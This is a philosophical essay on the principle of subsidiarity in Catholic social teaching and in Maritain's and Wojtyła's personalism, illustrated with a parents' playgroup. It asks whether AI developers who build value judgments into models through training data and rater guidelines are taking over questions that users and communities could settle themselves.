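# Human dignity and self-realization as a reason for subsidiarity, and what it implies for the values built into AI

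## What subsidiarity is and the two kinds of reason given for it

Subsidiarity is the principle that higher bodies should support lower ones and not take over tasks the lower ones can do. Lawyers and politicians encounter it most often in the European Union's treaty, where it limits what the Union may do in place of its member states. The principle took its modern form in Catholic social teaching, in a papal letter of 1931. Philosophers have since offered several rival defences of it. One is that people flourish by acting and choosing for themselves, alone and in the groups they form, so a body that takes over their tasks harms them even when it does the work well.

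The word *subsidiarity* comes from the Latin *subsidium*, which at first meant the troops that a commander kept in reserve behind the front line, ready to help whoever got into trouble. The Italian sociologist Donati (2009), in *What Does “Subsidiarity” Mean?*, thinks that the term now shifts between two meanings, helping somebody and preserving that person's autonomy, and that this ambivalence causes real conflicts.

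### The parts of the principle

The legal scholar Carozza (2003), in *Subsidiarity as a Structural Principle of International Human Rights Law*, combines the two meanings. In his working definition, each social and political group should help smaller or more local ones achieve their ends without taking over those tasks. By a "higher" group he means one with broader scope and authority, whatever its size.

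For example, a dozen families might run a playgroup in a church hall three mornings a week. The parents take turns supervising, keep a small shared fund, and have agreed on what the children eat, whether anyone says grace, and what to do about a child who bites. The group works, but the town hall decides to take it over. It sends trained staff, a timetable and a written behaviour policy, and the parents are welcome to keep bringing their children.

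The negative half of subsidiarity rules out takeovers like that, in which a higher body does or decides what a lower one could do or decide itself. The legal philosopher Finnis (2013), in *A Response to Harel, Hope, and Schwartz*, compares this to what a board of directors does, or someone who has bought an enterprise outright and now manages it. Regulation is different. Neither the courts nor the government may manage or direct the English Parliament, he points out, yet the criminal law still applies inside the building. By the same reasoning, the town hall may insist on a fire exit and vet the adults who look after the children, but it may not aim to run the morning itself.

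The positive half of subsidiarity requires the larger body to help the smaller one. If the church hall roof falls in, the town hall should offer the playgroup a room, and Carozza describes this as a duty of the public authority as well as a right. The idea is much older than the word. In *Subsidiarity*, the Oslo philosopher Follesdal (2025) finds a version in Mencius, the Confucian thinker of the fourth century BC. Mencius gave the family first responsibility for those unable to care for themselves, then the community network, and last the ruler. He also held that a ruler's taxes must not leave people unable to carry out their own duties. A town hall would break this rule if it charged so much for the room that the playgroup had to close, even if it never tried to run the playgroup itself.

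The competence condition limits subsidiarity to tasks the lower body is able to perform. Da Silva and Weinstock report in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept* that most definitions include some such proviso. If the playgroup shrinks to two exhausted parents and nobody is watching the door, the presumption in its favour lapses. It is less clear whether a group counts as competent if it could manage with a small grant and a first-aid course. The positive half of subsidiarity suggests that the town hall should try the grant before it sends staff, since the help is meant to enable the group to do its own work. A stricter reading, on which a group must show that it can cope unaided, would hand over many more tasks to higher bodies. Da Silva and Weinstock note that if few local bodies can show they are capable, the principle will mostly centralise, despite its decentralising reputation.

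Follesdal describes subsidiarity as a rebuttable presumption in favour of the more local unit, with the burden of argument on whoever wants to centralise. This is a useful formulation as long as it isn't reduced to the slogan that every decision belongs at the lowest possible level, a reading that Chaplin (2014), in *Subsidiarity and Social Pluralism*, calls a significant misunderstanding. As he reads it, the Catholic tradition starts from the idea that human beings need many kinds of community to flourish, and that each kind may properly claim a sphere of self-government. On that view the playgroup is an intermediate body, an association between the individual and the state like a family, a union or a church, and not merely the lowest level of the town's administration.

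Much confusion in the literature comes from conflating these two pictures. In *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups*, Da Silva separates a constitutional approach, which divides powers among levels of government, from an intermediary approach, which concerns how far a state or other overarching authority may reach into groups with claims of their own. He thinks subsidiarity contributes something distinctive only in the second approach. Many kinds of group may qualify. Maria Cahill, a legal theorist Da Silva discusses, allows that even a boxing club could have a valid claim if it needs a sphere of authority to protect its members' ends. The same reasoning would surely cover a playgroup with that need.

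### The equal-result test

Most people defending the playgroup would begin with results. The parents know which child naps at ten and which one is afraid of the caretaker's dog. They cost the town nothing, and if they make a silly rule, only a dozen families have to live with it. These are instrumental grounds for subsidiarity, meaning reasons that rest on its results, such as efficiency or better information, and they are often very good ones. An intrinsic ground is a reason that holds even if the higher body would do the task as well or better.

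To tell the two kinds of reason apart, suppose that the town hall would run the playgroup exactly as well as the parents do, at the same cost and with the children just as safe and happy. Does any reason against the takeover remain?

Someone who cares only about efficiency has to answer no, because if the results are equal, it makes no difference who produces them. A legal default can hide this. If the law leaves a task with the local unit unless a central one would do it more effectively, the parents keep the task when results are equal. But this rule does not imply that the town hall would wrong anyone by stepping in, and it gives the task to the town hall as soon as the town hall would do slightly better. It is therefore safer to run the test twice, once with equal results and once with the higher body slightly ahead.

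The European treaty's version of subsidiarity is hard to classify. Under Article 5(3), in areas outside its exclusive competence, the Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve an objective and the Union can achieve it better. Read literally, the clause lets a state that does a task well enough keep it even if the Union would do it better, which efficiency alone would not justify. But the clause compares only outcomes, and it gives no reason why doing well enough should suffice. Da Silva reports that Cahill and Finnis dismiss the European version as a basic efficiency principle at odds with the historical use of the term.

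Carozza writes that the basis of subsidiarity is "personalistic, rather than contractual or utilitarian", so its force does not come from a concern for social efficiency or a need for political compromise. Personalism is the family of philosophies that judge social institutions by how they serve the person, understood as a free and relational agent. Personalists hold that each human being has a worth that comes before the state and every other grouping, and that these groupings exist so that persons may flourish. They also hold that flourishing consists partly in self-realization, which means becoming a fuller person through one's own choices and acts, as distinct from having one's wants met. Carozza cites Finnis for the crucial step, that one fully participates in human goods only by acting.

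Someone who copies a crossword's answers from the back of the paper gets a full and correct grid but misses what made the crossword worth doing. Likewise, the parents who argued through an uncomfortable evening about the child who bites, and agreed on a rule they could all live with, have a rule that they made themselves. A sound policy from the town hall would not give them that, even if it matched their rule word for word. For a personalist, making the rule has a value of its own, which is lost when the town hall takes over, however good its policy is.

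Carozza insists that people find fulfilment only in association with others, and he thinks that smaller communities in turn realize their purposes through their dealings with larger ones. He also holds that freedom includes the power to act as well as the absence of interference, so a government can enlarge someone's freedom by creating the conditions for her to find work. The personalist therefore has a reason to support the positive half of the principle as well as the negative one, unlike people who rely on some other arguments for leaving people alone.

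An economist might object that the test is rigged. If the parents' growth counts as one of the results, then the results were never equal, and the objection to the takeover is instrumental after all, with a longer list of benefits. The economist is partly right, because others could supply some of what the parents gain. If the parents lost only the chance to learn to chair a meeting, the town hall could put on an evening course. But the personalist can reply that having brought the result about oneself is a good that nobody else can supply, however good the town hall's staff. "Result" in the test therefore has to mean what the task is for, here the care of the children, and an intrinsic ground is one that still holds however well the higher body achieves that result.

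Personalism is not the only defence of subsidiarity that still applies when a town hall runs the parents' playgroup well. Follesdal sorts the defences into six, which appeal to immunity, non-domination, freedom, efficiency, perfectionist justice and legitimacy. A defender who fears domination would still object if the town hall had unchecked power over the parents, and so would a democrat who believes that the people most affected by a decision should have the most say in it. The personalist differs in holding that the parents lose something in their own lives as agents, and not only in their standing towards the people in charge.

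The remaining reason is strong, but perhaps not always decisive. In *Perfectionism and subsidiarity*, Schwartz (2013) accepts that the principle protects some associations even from interventions that would succeed in making their members better persons. He doubts that this protection should always prevail, since the importance of the state's aim also counts. Finnis, replying to him, agrees that a takeover can be wrongful even when people welcome it, invite it or freely agree to it, as when tired parents are glad to see the town hall step in.

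On the other hand, a household doesn't seem to lose anything of this kind when the council empties its bins. The personalist reason seems to matter most when a task calls for judgment about how to live and what to teach one's children, as questions of value do, and least when the task is a chore.

### How a developer's value judgments enter an AI model

The higher body in the test need not be a town hall. Carozza says that his conclusions do not apply only to the state, and a company whose product answers questions for very large numbers of people is at least a candidate for the higher body. In the case of AI, the developer is the company that trains a model. The operator is the organisation that builds a service on it, such as a firm that offers an advice app for parents. The user is the person who uses the service. When one of the playgroup parents asks the app to draft a rule about biting,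 or asks whether it is wrong to tell children that Father Christmas exists, the reply will lean towards some view, partly because of choices the developer made long before.

The first of these choices is what to include in the training data. A language model starts by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The developer decides which books, websites and languages go into the collection and what to filter out. These decisions affect which opinions the model will reproduce as ordinary and which it will barely learn. If most of the parenting advice in the collection comes from one country, the model will tend to give that country's advice, even if nobody intended it to.

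After this first stage, the developer trains the model to behave as an assistant. People write sample answers for it to imitate. Others compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, usually using the developer's written guidelines, and a training procedure adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. A rater who chooses between a blunt answer about smacking children and a tactful one is making a value judgment, and so was whoever wrote the guideline. The developer can also replace many of the raters with a written list of principles and have another model grade the answers against it, so that a few sentences written by the developer replace thousands of separate human judgments.

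Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also publish rules of behaviour for their models. The operator adds instructions, such as limiting the app to child care, and the user can ask for a different tone or point of view. The developer determines how far these instructions and requests can change the model's behaviour. An operator or user can change a default, which is how the model behaves without other instructions, but neither can change a binding rule set by the developer.

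A developer cannot avoid building some leanings into a model. A model with none could not advise parents about biting, and even a policy of always presenting several views reflects a view about how to advise them. Some leanings are accidents of the data, and these may not count as takeovers in Finnis's sense, which involves an aim to direct. Still, many of the choices are deliberate, and they concern matters that families, congregations and clubs have been used to settling for themselves. The excellence of the model's advice may be no defence, because it would answer an instrumental objection but not the personalist one. Does the argument from human dignity and self-realization show that AI developers are wrong to settle value questions that users and their communities could settle themselves?

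## The Catholic argument that taking over a person's tasks is a wrong

The best-known statement of subsidiarity takes up two paragraphs of *Quadragesimo Anno*, an encyclical (a letter from a pope to the bishops of the Church) that Pius XI issued in 1931 to mark forty years since Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers. Most of it concerns wages, property and class conflict. Pius introduces subsidiarity by complaining that individualism has wrecked the associations that once stood between people and their government, so that "there remain virtually only individuals and the State", and that the state is overwhelmed by the work the associations used to do.

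### What Pius XI wrote

In paragraph 79, Pius XI concedes that conditions have changed and that only large associations can now do many things that small ones used to do. But he calls it "gravely wrong" for the community to take over what individuals can manage through their own effort and enterprise. He also calls it an injustice, and "a grave evil and disturbance of right order", to assign to a higher association what lesser ones can do.

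Pius XI makes two separate charges, injustice and disturbance of right order, and does not rank them. The Vatican's official handbook, the *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2006), defines justice as the will to give God and neighbour their due. An injustice therefore has a victim, who has lost what was theirs. A disturbance of right order is a fault in how a society is organized, and it could exist even if nobody in particular had grounds to complain.

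Pius XI also does not ask whether the higher body would do the task better than the people it replaces. Abraham Lincoln had made that comparison in the mid-nineteenth century, when he wrote that government exists to do for people what they cannot do at all, or cannot do so well, for themselves. By Lincoln's rule, the town hall may take over the playgroup as soon as it would run it better than the parents. Pius XI asks only whether the parents can run it. As worded, then, his ban still applies in the equal-result test, and also in the harder version, where the higher body does slightly better.

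Pius XI argues that every social activity ought by its nature to help the members of the body social and "never destroy and absorb them". The Latin for "help" here is *subsidium*, a word also used for reserve troops, who strengthen a line in trouble without replacing the soldiers already in it. By "members" he seems to mean mainly groups, since four paragraphs later he describes the "well-ordered members of the social body" as industries and professions.

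In paragraph 80, Pius XI says the state should leave "matters and concerns of lesser importance" to subordinate groups, because they would otherwise dissipate its efforts. It can then do more effectively what it alone can do, "directing, watching, urging, restraining", as the occasion requires, which gives it considerable power. Finnis objected to the town hall's directing the playgroup, yet Pius XI lists direction among the state's proper tasks. The two positions are compatible if the state steers the economy as a whole and leaves each group to run its own affairs. Pius XI does say a little later that free competition cannot direct economic life, but he does not make that distinction in these paragraphs.

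The tone also changes. In paragraph 79 a takeover is an injustice, while in paragraph 80 the grounds for restraint are instrumental: a busy government will be stronger, happier and more prosperous for it. The phrase "of lesser importance" also fits badly with the idea that something precious has been taken, since the parents would hardly agree that bringing up their children is a minor matter.

### The drafters and their sources

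Pius XI gave the job of drafting the letter to Wlodimir Ledochowski, the head of the Jesuit order, who passed it in strict secrecy to von Nell-Bruening, a German Jesuit of about forty. Von Nell-Bruening's memoir, *The Drafting of Quadragesimo Anno* (1985), is the main first-hand account because he destroyed his papers in the 1930s to keep them from the Gestapo. He met the pope once during the work, and the only remark he could recall exactly was about a poor typewriter.

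Von Nell-Bruening, an economist and lawyer, says he took his social philosophy from a fellow Jesuit, Gustav Gundlach, whose thought he had soaked up "like a dried-out sponge". He also raised topics for the encyclical at meetings of the Königswinter group, a circle of Catholic social thinkers, without telling them why. They were later astonished to find so many of their own ideas in the encyclical.

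Gundlach was a follower of Heinrich Pesch, who founded solidarism, a theory that sought a path between individualism and collectivism. Pesch was influenced by Wilhelm von Ketteler, the nineteenth-century bishop of Mainz. Armstrong (2016) traces a second, independent line of influence to Luigi Taparelli d'Azeglio, an Italian Jesuit who died in 1862. It is hard to tell from the memoir how much Taparelli shaped the 1931 text, since it credits Gundlach and the Königswinter group and mentions neither Taparelli nor Ketteler.

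The nineteenth-century writers were concerned with the standing of groups. Brennan (2012), in *Subsidiarity in the Tradition of Catholic Social Doctrine*, traces the principle to the neo-scholastic revival, a return to the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas that helped the Church defend itself after the French Revolution had tried to eliminate every society other than the state. He understands subsidiarity as an account of what a society is made of, in which people reach the common good through many kinds of society, each with a genuine authority of its own. He denies that it is a policy of devolving power or of checking one power with another. His reading is close to the "right order" of paragraph 79, and it explains why Pius XI could state the principle without mentioning personal growth.

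One shouldn't read too much into single words, because three Latinists in succession polished von Nell-Breuning's rough Latin, mostly for elegance, and only he checked the result for accuracy. At eighty, he called the whole procedure "frighteningly irresponsible".

### Austria and Portugal

The vagueness about order had consequences. Shortly before the draft was finished, Pius XI sent over a handwritten note on Italian fascism, which became paragraphs 91 to 96. He describes a system in which the state sets up one recognised syndicate for each trade, everyone in the trade pays its dues whether they join or not, and strikes are forbidden. He finds "obvious advantages" in this. He then reports that some people worry the state is "substituting itself for free activity" when it should confine itself to necessary help, the same complaint as in paragraph 79. Von Nell-Bruening read the praise as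 diplomatic irony, and Mussolini was angry enough to turn on the Catholic youth organisations. In old age von Nell-Bruening concluded that the pope had not understood fascism, and that the inserted note was the main reason the whole scheme was misunderstood.

In May 1934 Austria's authoritarian government adopted a constitution organised by occupational estates and presented it as the realisation of *Quadragesimo Anno*. Salazar's dictatorship in Portugal, with its state-run corporations, also appealed to the encyclical. Von Nell-Bruening, who was dismayed that Pius XI praised the Austrian version, calls a "*Quadragesimo Anno* state" a contradiction in terms, because paragraph 86 leaves citizens free to choose their form of government.

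The text favors his reading, since it also insists that people may found associations and adopt whatever rules they judge suitable. Still, the pope who signed the letter did not see the contradiction. If a takeover is wrong because it disturbs order, a government can claim to put things right by arranging every trade in its proper rank, and the arrangement may look complete even though nobody inside it decides anything. An argument that starts from people's own choosing rules this out, since a guild that the state has designed and filled is not one that its members chose.

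### From right order to the person

Paragraphs 79 and 80 of the 1931 text are not personalist if we follow von Nell-Bruening's rule that an official document means what its wording means, whatever the drafter or even the pope had in mind. The encyclical contains some elements of a personalist argument. Pius XI mentions individuals' "own initiative and industry", says elsewhere that labour is no mere commodity because the worker's human dignity is in it, and repeats Leo XIII's view that workers' associations should aim above all at the moral and religious perfection of their members. But he never gives any of this as the reason why a takeover is unjust.

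Personalism was only beginning as a school when the encyclical appeared. Emmanuel Mounier, whom Puggioni (2013) treats as perhaps its father in *The social and economic message of Benedict XVI's Caritas in Veritate*, founded his journal *Esprit* the following year. The German theologian Ostheimer (2012) notes that people who state the principle of subsidiarity usually add that it promotes the individual's personal development, which fairly describes how the reason became attached to the rule. Guitián reports that present-day followers of Aquinas credit him with having already based the later principle on the person's dignity and freedom, by comparing human government with the way God governs the universe. That may be a good reading of Aquinas, but paragraph 79 doesn't give this reason.

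Later popes did put it there. John XXIII, in *Mater et Magistra* (1961), repeated the principle and made explicit that it includes a right and duty of public authorities to intervene. He also wrote that every person needs by nature to express himself in his work and so to perfect his own being. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the summary of Catholic belief issued under John Paul II, now describes the danger of excessive state intervention as a danger to "personal freedom and initiative" (text from the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, USCCB). The comparison with God also returns. In a passage reprinted by the Acton Institute, an American think tank, rulers are to learn from how greatly God respects human freedom in governing the world.

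The *Compendium* quotes Pius XI's principle in full, though without the concession about large associations, and justifies it differently. Its chapter on principles, reproduced on the website Catholic Culture, begins from the dignity of the person, which it says nobody can promote without caring for families, groups and associations. It says that a group that must hand over its functions is "denied" its "dignity and essential place". Puggioni describes this as the handbook's general pattern, with human dignity as the root from which the other principles grow like leaves.

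Benedict XVI (2009), in *Caritas in Veritate*, goes furthest. He calls subsidiarity "an expression of inalienable human freedom" and says that it is first of all a form of assistance to the human person, given through the autonomy of intermediate bodies. In *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), the help went to the members of the social body, who were largely groups, whereas Benedict directs it to persons and treats groups as the means of reaching them. He rightly cites the earlier encyclical for the principle, because he keeps its rule, though he gives that rule a new justification.

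### The argument in four steps

No single one of these texts contains the personalist argument from beginning to end. Together they yield the following:

1. Persons are fulfilled partly by their own choosing and doing.
2. Much of this choosing and doing happens in associations.
3. A takeover removes the occasion for it.
4. So a takeover harms people even when the result is good.

The clearest support for the idea that people are fulfilled by acting is John XXIII's remark about work. The Catholic philosophers Jacques Maritain and Karol Wojtyła, later John Paul II, give the idea a fuller philosophical treatment. The *Compendium* goes beyond work and says that freedom requires that people be allowed to follow their own vocation, seek the truth, choose their state of life and pursue economic, social or political initiatives, within the limits of the common good. Benedict insists that truth and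 love "can only be received as a gift", so he could not accept that people bring about everything valuable in their lives themselves. The argument needs only the weaker claim that they bring about some of it.

The *Catechism* says that joining with others in associations develops a person's "sense of initiative and responsibility". Benedict makes a stronger claim, that human beings become who they are through their relations with others and mature as they live those relations well. Brennan, in a passage that Armstrong quotes, is more exact, saying that societies give people the opportunity for activities that perfect them, in particular by causing good in others. On that account, a parent in the playgroup gains something by looking after other people's children that she would not gain by managing her own household perfectly. A takeover would therefore deprive the parents of something even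 if it left each of them free to make choices at home.

In its modest version, the claim that a takeover removes the occasion is nearly true by definition, because if the town hall decides what to do about biting, the parents don't. The *Compendium* goes further, warning that the denial of subsidiarity "limits and sometimes even destroys the spirit of freedom and initiative". This is a prediction about character, and the *Compendium* supports it only with the words "experience shows". It may well be right, but evidence is needed to show whether people who lose one task become passive or turn their energy to another.

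The modest version also faces a difficulty. If fulfilment lies in choosing and doing things in general, a parent whose playgroup is taken over could make up the loss by starting a choir. A defender needs to say that some tasks are not interchangeable. The Compendium offers the beginnings of an answer when it calls for special respect for associations in their "fundamental choices", and in choices that others cannot make for them. Deciding how one's children should learn right from wrong fits that description better than running a raffle.

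Unlike ordinary arguments about efficiency, this argument concludes that there is harm even when the result is good. The closest statement in an official text is another sentence of *Mater et Magistra*, in which John XXIII judges an economic system unjust if it robs people of responsibility and the chance to use their initiative, however much wealth it produces and however fairly it shares that wealth. He is writing about an economy rather than a playgroup, but his reasoning doesn't seem to depend on scale.

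The four steps show a harm, but Pius XI spoke of an injustice, and not every harm is a wrong. A better baker who opens across the street may put the old one out of business without wronging him. To show that taking over the parents' task wrongs them, one must show that the task was in some way their own. For families, the *Compendium* does this directly. It says that the family has rights that do not come from the state, and that public authorities may not take away tasks which the family can accomplish well "by itself or in free association with other families". The playgroup fits this description almost exactly. It is harder to say what gives a boxing club or a trade association a comparable claim to its tasks.

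Benedict offers what seems to me the most promising way to close the gap. Subsidiarity respects dignity, he writes, because it recognises in the person "a subject who is always capable of giving something to others". If so, taking over from people who were coping treats them as mere recipients, which would wrong them regardless of who owned the task. This argument depends heavily on what the takeover expresses, though. A town hall that absorbs the playgroup because it thinks the parents are incapable plainly fails to respect them. It is less certain that it fails to respect them if it absorbs the playgroup in a general reorganisation, with regret and no opinion of the parents.

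### Solidarity and the charge of neglect

The claim that too much help injures people's dignity could give an excuse to a government that doesn't want to pay for any. In 2012 the Republican congressman Paul Ryan appealed to Catholic social teaching at Georgetown University to defend his plan to cut federal spending and shrink the welfare state. Wilson recounts in *Catholic doctrine does not fit easily with typical approaches* that a group of Georgetown scholars also drew on Catholic teaching when they replied that the plan was unduly harsh on the poor.

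The Catholic answer is that subsidiarity must be paired with solidarity, which the *Compendium* presents as both a social principle and a moral virtue, based on the equal dignity of all and the interdependence of people and nations. Benedict writes that subsidiarity without solidarity "gives way to social privatism", while solidarity without subsidiarity becomes paternalist assistance that demeans those in need. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, observed that Catholics fond of the word "subsidiarity" are often uneasy with "solidarity", and welcomed an encyclical that treats both as necessary.

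Solidarity was part of the principle from early on. Pius XI, following Leo XIII, held that the state must give its chief consideration to the weak and the poor, because the rich have defences of their own. *The Pre-History of Subsidiarity* (Moreland 2017) quotes the theologian Joseph Komonchak, who finds in subsidiarity a positive demand that communities enable and encourage individuals to act, as well as permit them to. *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity*, Kammer's article on the principle's place in current political debate, begins its quotation of Pius XI with his sentence about large associations, and a reader who starts there is less likely to think he opposed big institutions.

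Together, the two principles rule out the view that the state may stop helping people because help is bad for them, and the view that it may take over whatever it finances. They do not determine a budget. Ryan could argue that his cuts would revive local charity, and the scholars could argue that local charity was already overwhelmed, but the principles would not settle that factual dispute.

The *Compendium* is most specific about emergencies. The state may step in where civil society cannot support an initiative by itself, or where only public authority can correct a serious injustice, but the substitution must not last "any longer than is absolutely necessary". Benedict similarly wants assistance for groups that cannot manage alone to be "always designed to achieve their emancipation". This changes what follows when a group fails the competence condition. Suppose that half the playgroup's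 parents fall ill and the town hall sends staff for a term. On Benedict's view, the town hall has to run the sessions so that the parents can take them back, which probably means keeping their rules, having the well parents help, and agreeing at the start on a handover date. Without that requirement, the town hall could keep running the sessions, because the presumption in the parents' favour lapsed when they could not do the task.

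## Maritain and Wojtyła on becoming a person through action

The church documents assert that people find fulfilment partly in their own choosing and doing, the first of the four steps, but offer little argument for it. Maritain and Wojtyła supply one. Maritain, a Frenchman who later argued that people of different creeds could agree on a list of human rights without agreeing on the reasons, explains what a person is and why no society may treat one as a mere part. Wojtyła, who taught and wrote in communist Poland before he became pope, explains what happens in a person who acts. Neither set out to write a theory of subsidiarity, and their arguments support some versions of it better than others.

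### Maritain on the individual and the person

Maritain opens *The Person and the Common Good* (1946) by asking whether the parish exists for the parishioner or the parishioner for the parish, and he thinks any one-sided answer is wrong. His own answer depends on distinguishing two aspects of every human being. As individuals, we are material things, members of a species, needy and inclined to take things for ourselves. As persons, we are spiritual beings who can know and love, and who have some mastery over our actions. A human being is wholly both, he says, just as a painting is wholly a mixture of chemicals and wholly a work of beauty.

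Because we are needy and limited, we depend on society, and its good ranks above anyone's private good. But a person is also a whole, with a destiny beyond any earthly society, which for Maritain is union with God. A human society is therefore a whole made up of wholes. A beehive, by contrast, has a public good, the smooth working of the hive, but he says it has no common good, because nothing comes back to each bee for its own sake. The common good of a city has to return to its members and help them live as persons. He includes in it roads, ports and schools, as well as civic conscience, friendship and a sense of liberty. A well-run playgroup would therefore count, and so would the parents' ability to settle a quarrel fairly. A town that improved its playgroup in a way that took away that ability might be no better off.

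Critics thought this placed the person above any obligation to society. Eschmann (1945), in *In Defense of Jacques Maritain*, reports that the philosopher Charles De Koninck accused personalists of refusing to subordinate anyone to any good but God's, and complains that De Koninck cites no text to support this. Maritain's own book supports Eschmann. In it, Maritain allows a city to oblige its citizens to risk their lives in a just war, though never to decree one man's death for the safety of the rest.

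Being a person is also something people have to achieve. Maritain repeats a saying he traces to the Greek poet Pindar, "man must become what he is". In his view, nature provides only a sketch, which each of us completes through the will, and every free act moves us towards either the generosity of a person or the grasping of a mere individual. He therefore thinks that a teacher can prune and trim, but that the principle of growth inside the pupil matters most. The teacher only cooperates with that principle, and so helps without taking over.

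Maritain's ranking of contemplation above political life fits the argument for subsidiarity badly. He considers the soul's vision of God the most personal act. By his ranking, a mother who let the town hall run the playgroup so that she had time to pray would not be choosing the lower activity. He does say that people must sometimes leave nobler activities for the sake of the community. Even so, he argues more convincingly that some acts are irreplaceably one's own than that these include civic work such as sitting on a committee.

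### The state as an instrument

In *Man and the State* (1951), Maritain distinguishes the state from the body politic, which is the whole political society. The body politic includes families and the many associations that citizens freely found, which he thinks should be as autonomous as possible. The state is only the part that looks after law, public order and the general welfare, and it ranks above the other parts but below the whole. In a passage reproduced on the website *Jacques Maritain*, he describes it as an agency of specialists, "an instrument in the service of man". Abuse begins when the people who run this agency take it for the whole society.

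Maritain did not want a weak state, and he accepted that social justice gives modern governments more to do than earlier ones had. But he thought smaller societies should do for themselves whatever they can achieve through their members' free initiative. He also thought the state was too remote to manage industry or lead a nation's culture well. This last reason is instrumental, because it would not apply to a better-informed agency.

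The idea that the state is an instrument doesn't by itself rule out the state taking over people's work. A butler is also there to serve, and a good one may do almost everything for his employer. Showing that the town hall serves the parents badly when it does their work for them requires an account of how the parents benefit from doing it themselves.

### Wojtyła on what an act leaves behind

Wojtyła, in *The Acting Person* (1969), starts from the difference between what a person does and what merely happens in her. Hunger happens in her, but going without lunch to finish a letter to a friend is something she does. Such an act has an outward effect, the finished letter, which he calls transitive, and an inward effect, which he calls intransitive because it stays in the agent. By choosing the letter over lunch, she has made herself a slightly more faithful friend. Acts are soon over, he writes,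 but they "do not vanish without trace". He calls the power to shape oneself by choosing "self-determination".

This adds to the personalist's reply to the economist who wanted to count the parents' growth as one more benefit. When the parents agree on a rule about biting, the rule is the transitive effect, and the intransitive effect is that they have taken a stand on how to treat a child who hurts another. If an official writes the rule instead, any intransitive effect occurs in the official.

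In his later essay *The Person: Subject and Community*, Wojtyła says that each of us can reach the intransitive effect only through inner experience. His case that acts change people in this way therefore relies on readers recognising the effect in themselves. They probably will in serious moral matters, since people feel guilt over their own lies and not over lies they overhear. The claim is much less obvious for the choice of the children's snack, and he has no way of convincing someone who notices nothing.

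In the last chapter of *The Acting Person*, Wojtyła says that an act has value simply because it is a person's own, before any question of whether it is right. He calls this the *personalistic value* of the act. Moral value depends on it, since we don't praise or blame people for what others pushed them into. But a person's worth comes before the worth of anything she does, and someone too ill to act is still a person. On this account, a takeover blocks acts that would have shown the parents' worth but doesn't reduce that worth.

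### Participation and alienation

People do most things together, and Wojtyła asks what then becomes of the personalistic value. His answer is participation, which means acting with others so that one shares in the common result and still performs an act of one's own. Labourers digging a trench have a common goal, as do students at a lecture, but belonging to such a group does not settle whether each of them is really acting. One labourer may have taken on the job as his own while another only goes through the motions, and the trench will look the same in either case.

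A person can participate without getting his way. He may choose something because others have chosen it, provided he adopts it as a good of his own, so a father who argued for a stricter rule on biting and lost the vote can still participate by applying the agreed rule willingly. He can also participate by continuing to object. Wojtyła regards opposition as a form of solidarity when it comes from concern for the common good, and gives the example of parents who dispute the methods of the educational authorities. He adds that a community must let justified opposition have practical effect. A consultation evening would fail this test if town officials had already made their decision.

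Wojtyła argues that people lose participation through their own attitude when they merely comply, which he calls conformism, or when they withdraw. But the fault may lie in the system. If members see withdrawal as their only solution, he argues, the community has misunderstood its own good. If no parents come to meetings, an official shouldn't assume that they have nothing to lose. They may be staying away because of earlier takeovers.

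Wojtyła comes very close to the principle of subsidiarity in one passage. Solidarity, he writes, includes respect for the share that belongs to each member, and to take over duties "that are not mine" is intrinsically contrary to participation. He allows exceptions when the community needs someone to do more, because keeping strictly to one's own share would then be a failure of solidarity. He is writing about fellow members, not levels of government, so the rule also applies within the playgroup, where a mother who takes everybody's turn takes over the other parents' share.

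For Wojtyła, alienation is the loss of what participation protects, and it drains people of their humanity. Polish readers knew the term from Marxism, which traced alienation to the system of production. Wojtyła replies that people build such systems, so the prime cause is how they treat one another, in particular their forgetting that a fellow member is first of all a neighbour, a human being like themselves. *Participation or Alienation*, published in Church Life Journal, therefore treats the problem as one for the philosophy of the person. This should trouble defenders of subsidiarity, because returning the playgroup to the parents won't end alienation if three of them then run it as a clique.

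Wojtyła holds that only persons are acting subjects, and that a community consists of the relations among them. On this view, a group in which nobody really acts has no claim to be left alone, which helps with the case of the Austrian guilds of the 1930s. But the view may understate what groups contribute. Canaria argues that community is also where a person first emerges. This is plausible for the two-year-olds in the playgroup, who can hardly choose to join it.

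His account also helps answer the objection that parents who lose a playgroup could start a choir. He distinguishes groups that exist for a passing task from those whose members share a life, such as a family, a nation or a religious community. The need to participate is more acute in a shared life, so its tasks are harder to exchange for others. The playgroup falls somewhere in between because it exists for a task, but that task is bringing up children.

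Not every personalist shares Wojtyła's emphasis on how action changes the person who acts. Maritain counted at least a dozen personalist doctrines, some with nothing in common but the word "person". Emmanuel Mounier, the founder of *Esprit*, shared Maritain's hostility to both individualism and collectivism, but he was more of a campaigner and distrusted finished definitions of the person. In *Personalism* (1949) he says action should change the world outside us, form us, bring us closer to other people and enrich our values. Wojtyła sets outward effects aside to study the inward ones, while Mounier thought people should not take comfort in their own growth if the world around them stayed the same. Mounier also held that we only ever commit to imperfect causes, and that waiting for a pure one is a refusal of the human condition. He might well have asked the playgroup parents what they were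 doing for families who couldn't get a place.

### Deciding and executing

The town hall can take over from the parents by deciding for them or by doing their work. Suppose the town hall writes the rule about biting and leaves the parents to apply it, or the parents write the rule and the town hall sends an assistant to apply it. Which is the greater loss for the parents?

In Wojtyła's account, self-determination belongs to the will, so it requires a person's own decision. She can adopt a plan that others made, but if she only carries it out, her work comes close to being something that happens to her under other people's influence. Parents who apply the town hall's rule run this risk, because they still do all the work but no longer make the decision that made it theirs. They could make the work theirs again by examining the rule and coming to agree with it. Wojtyła calls conscience creative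 because it turns a norm from outside into a conviction. Advice is therefore no threat to self-realization, and even a rule drafted by someone else need not be one, if the parents are free to reject it.

A decision has to lead to something, since a man who resolves to apologise and never does has not apologised. But people don't always have to carry out their decisions with their own hands. When a woman has a builder put a ramp on her mother's house, the kindness is hers, even though the builder did the work.

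Carrying out a decision oneself still matters in two kinds of case. In the first, most of the deciding happens during the action. A rule may tell the adults to comfort the child who was bitten and talk to the biter once he is calm, but whoever is with the children has to judge when he is calm and what to say. An assistant who applied the parents' rule would be making many of their decisions. In the second, repeated action forms character. Wojtyła mentions the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, in which good and bad acts take root in a person as virtues and vices. A parent becomes patient by repeatedly acting patiently, and voting for a rule that requires patience is not enough.

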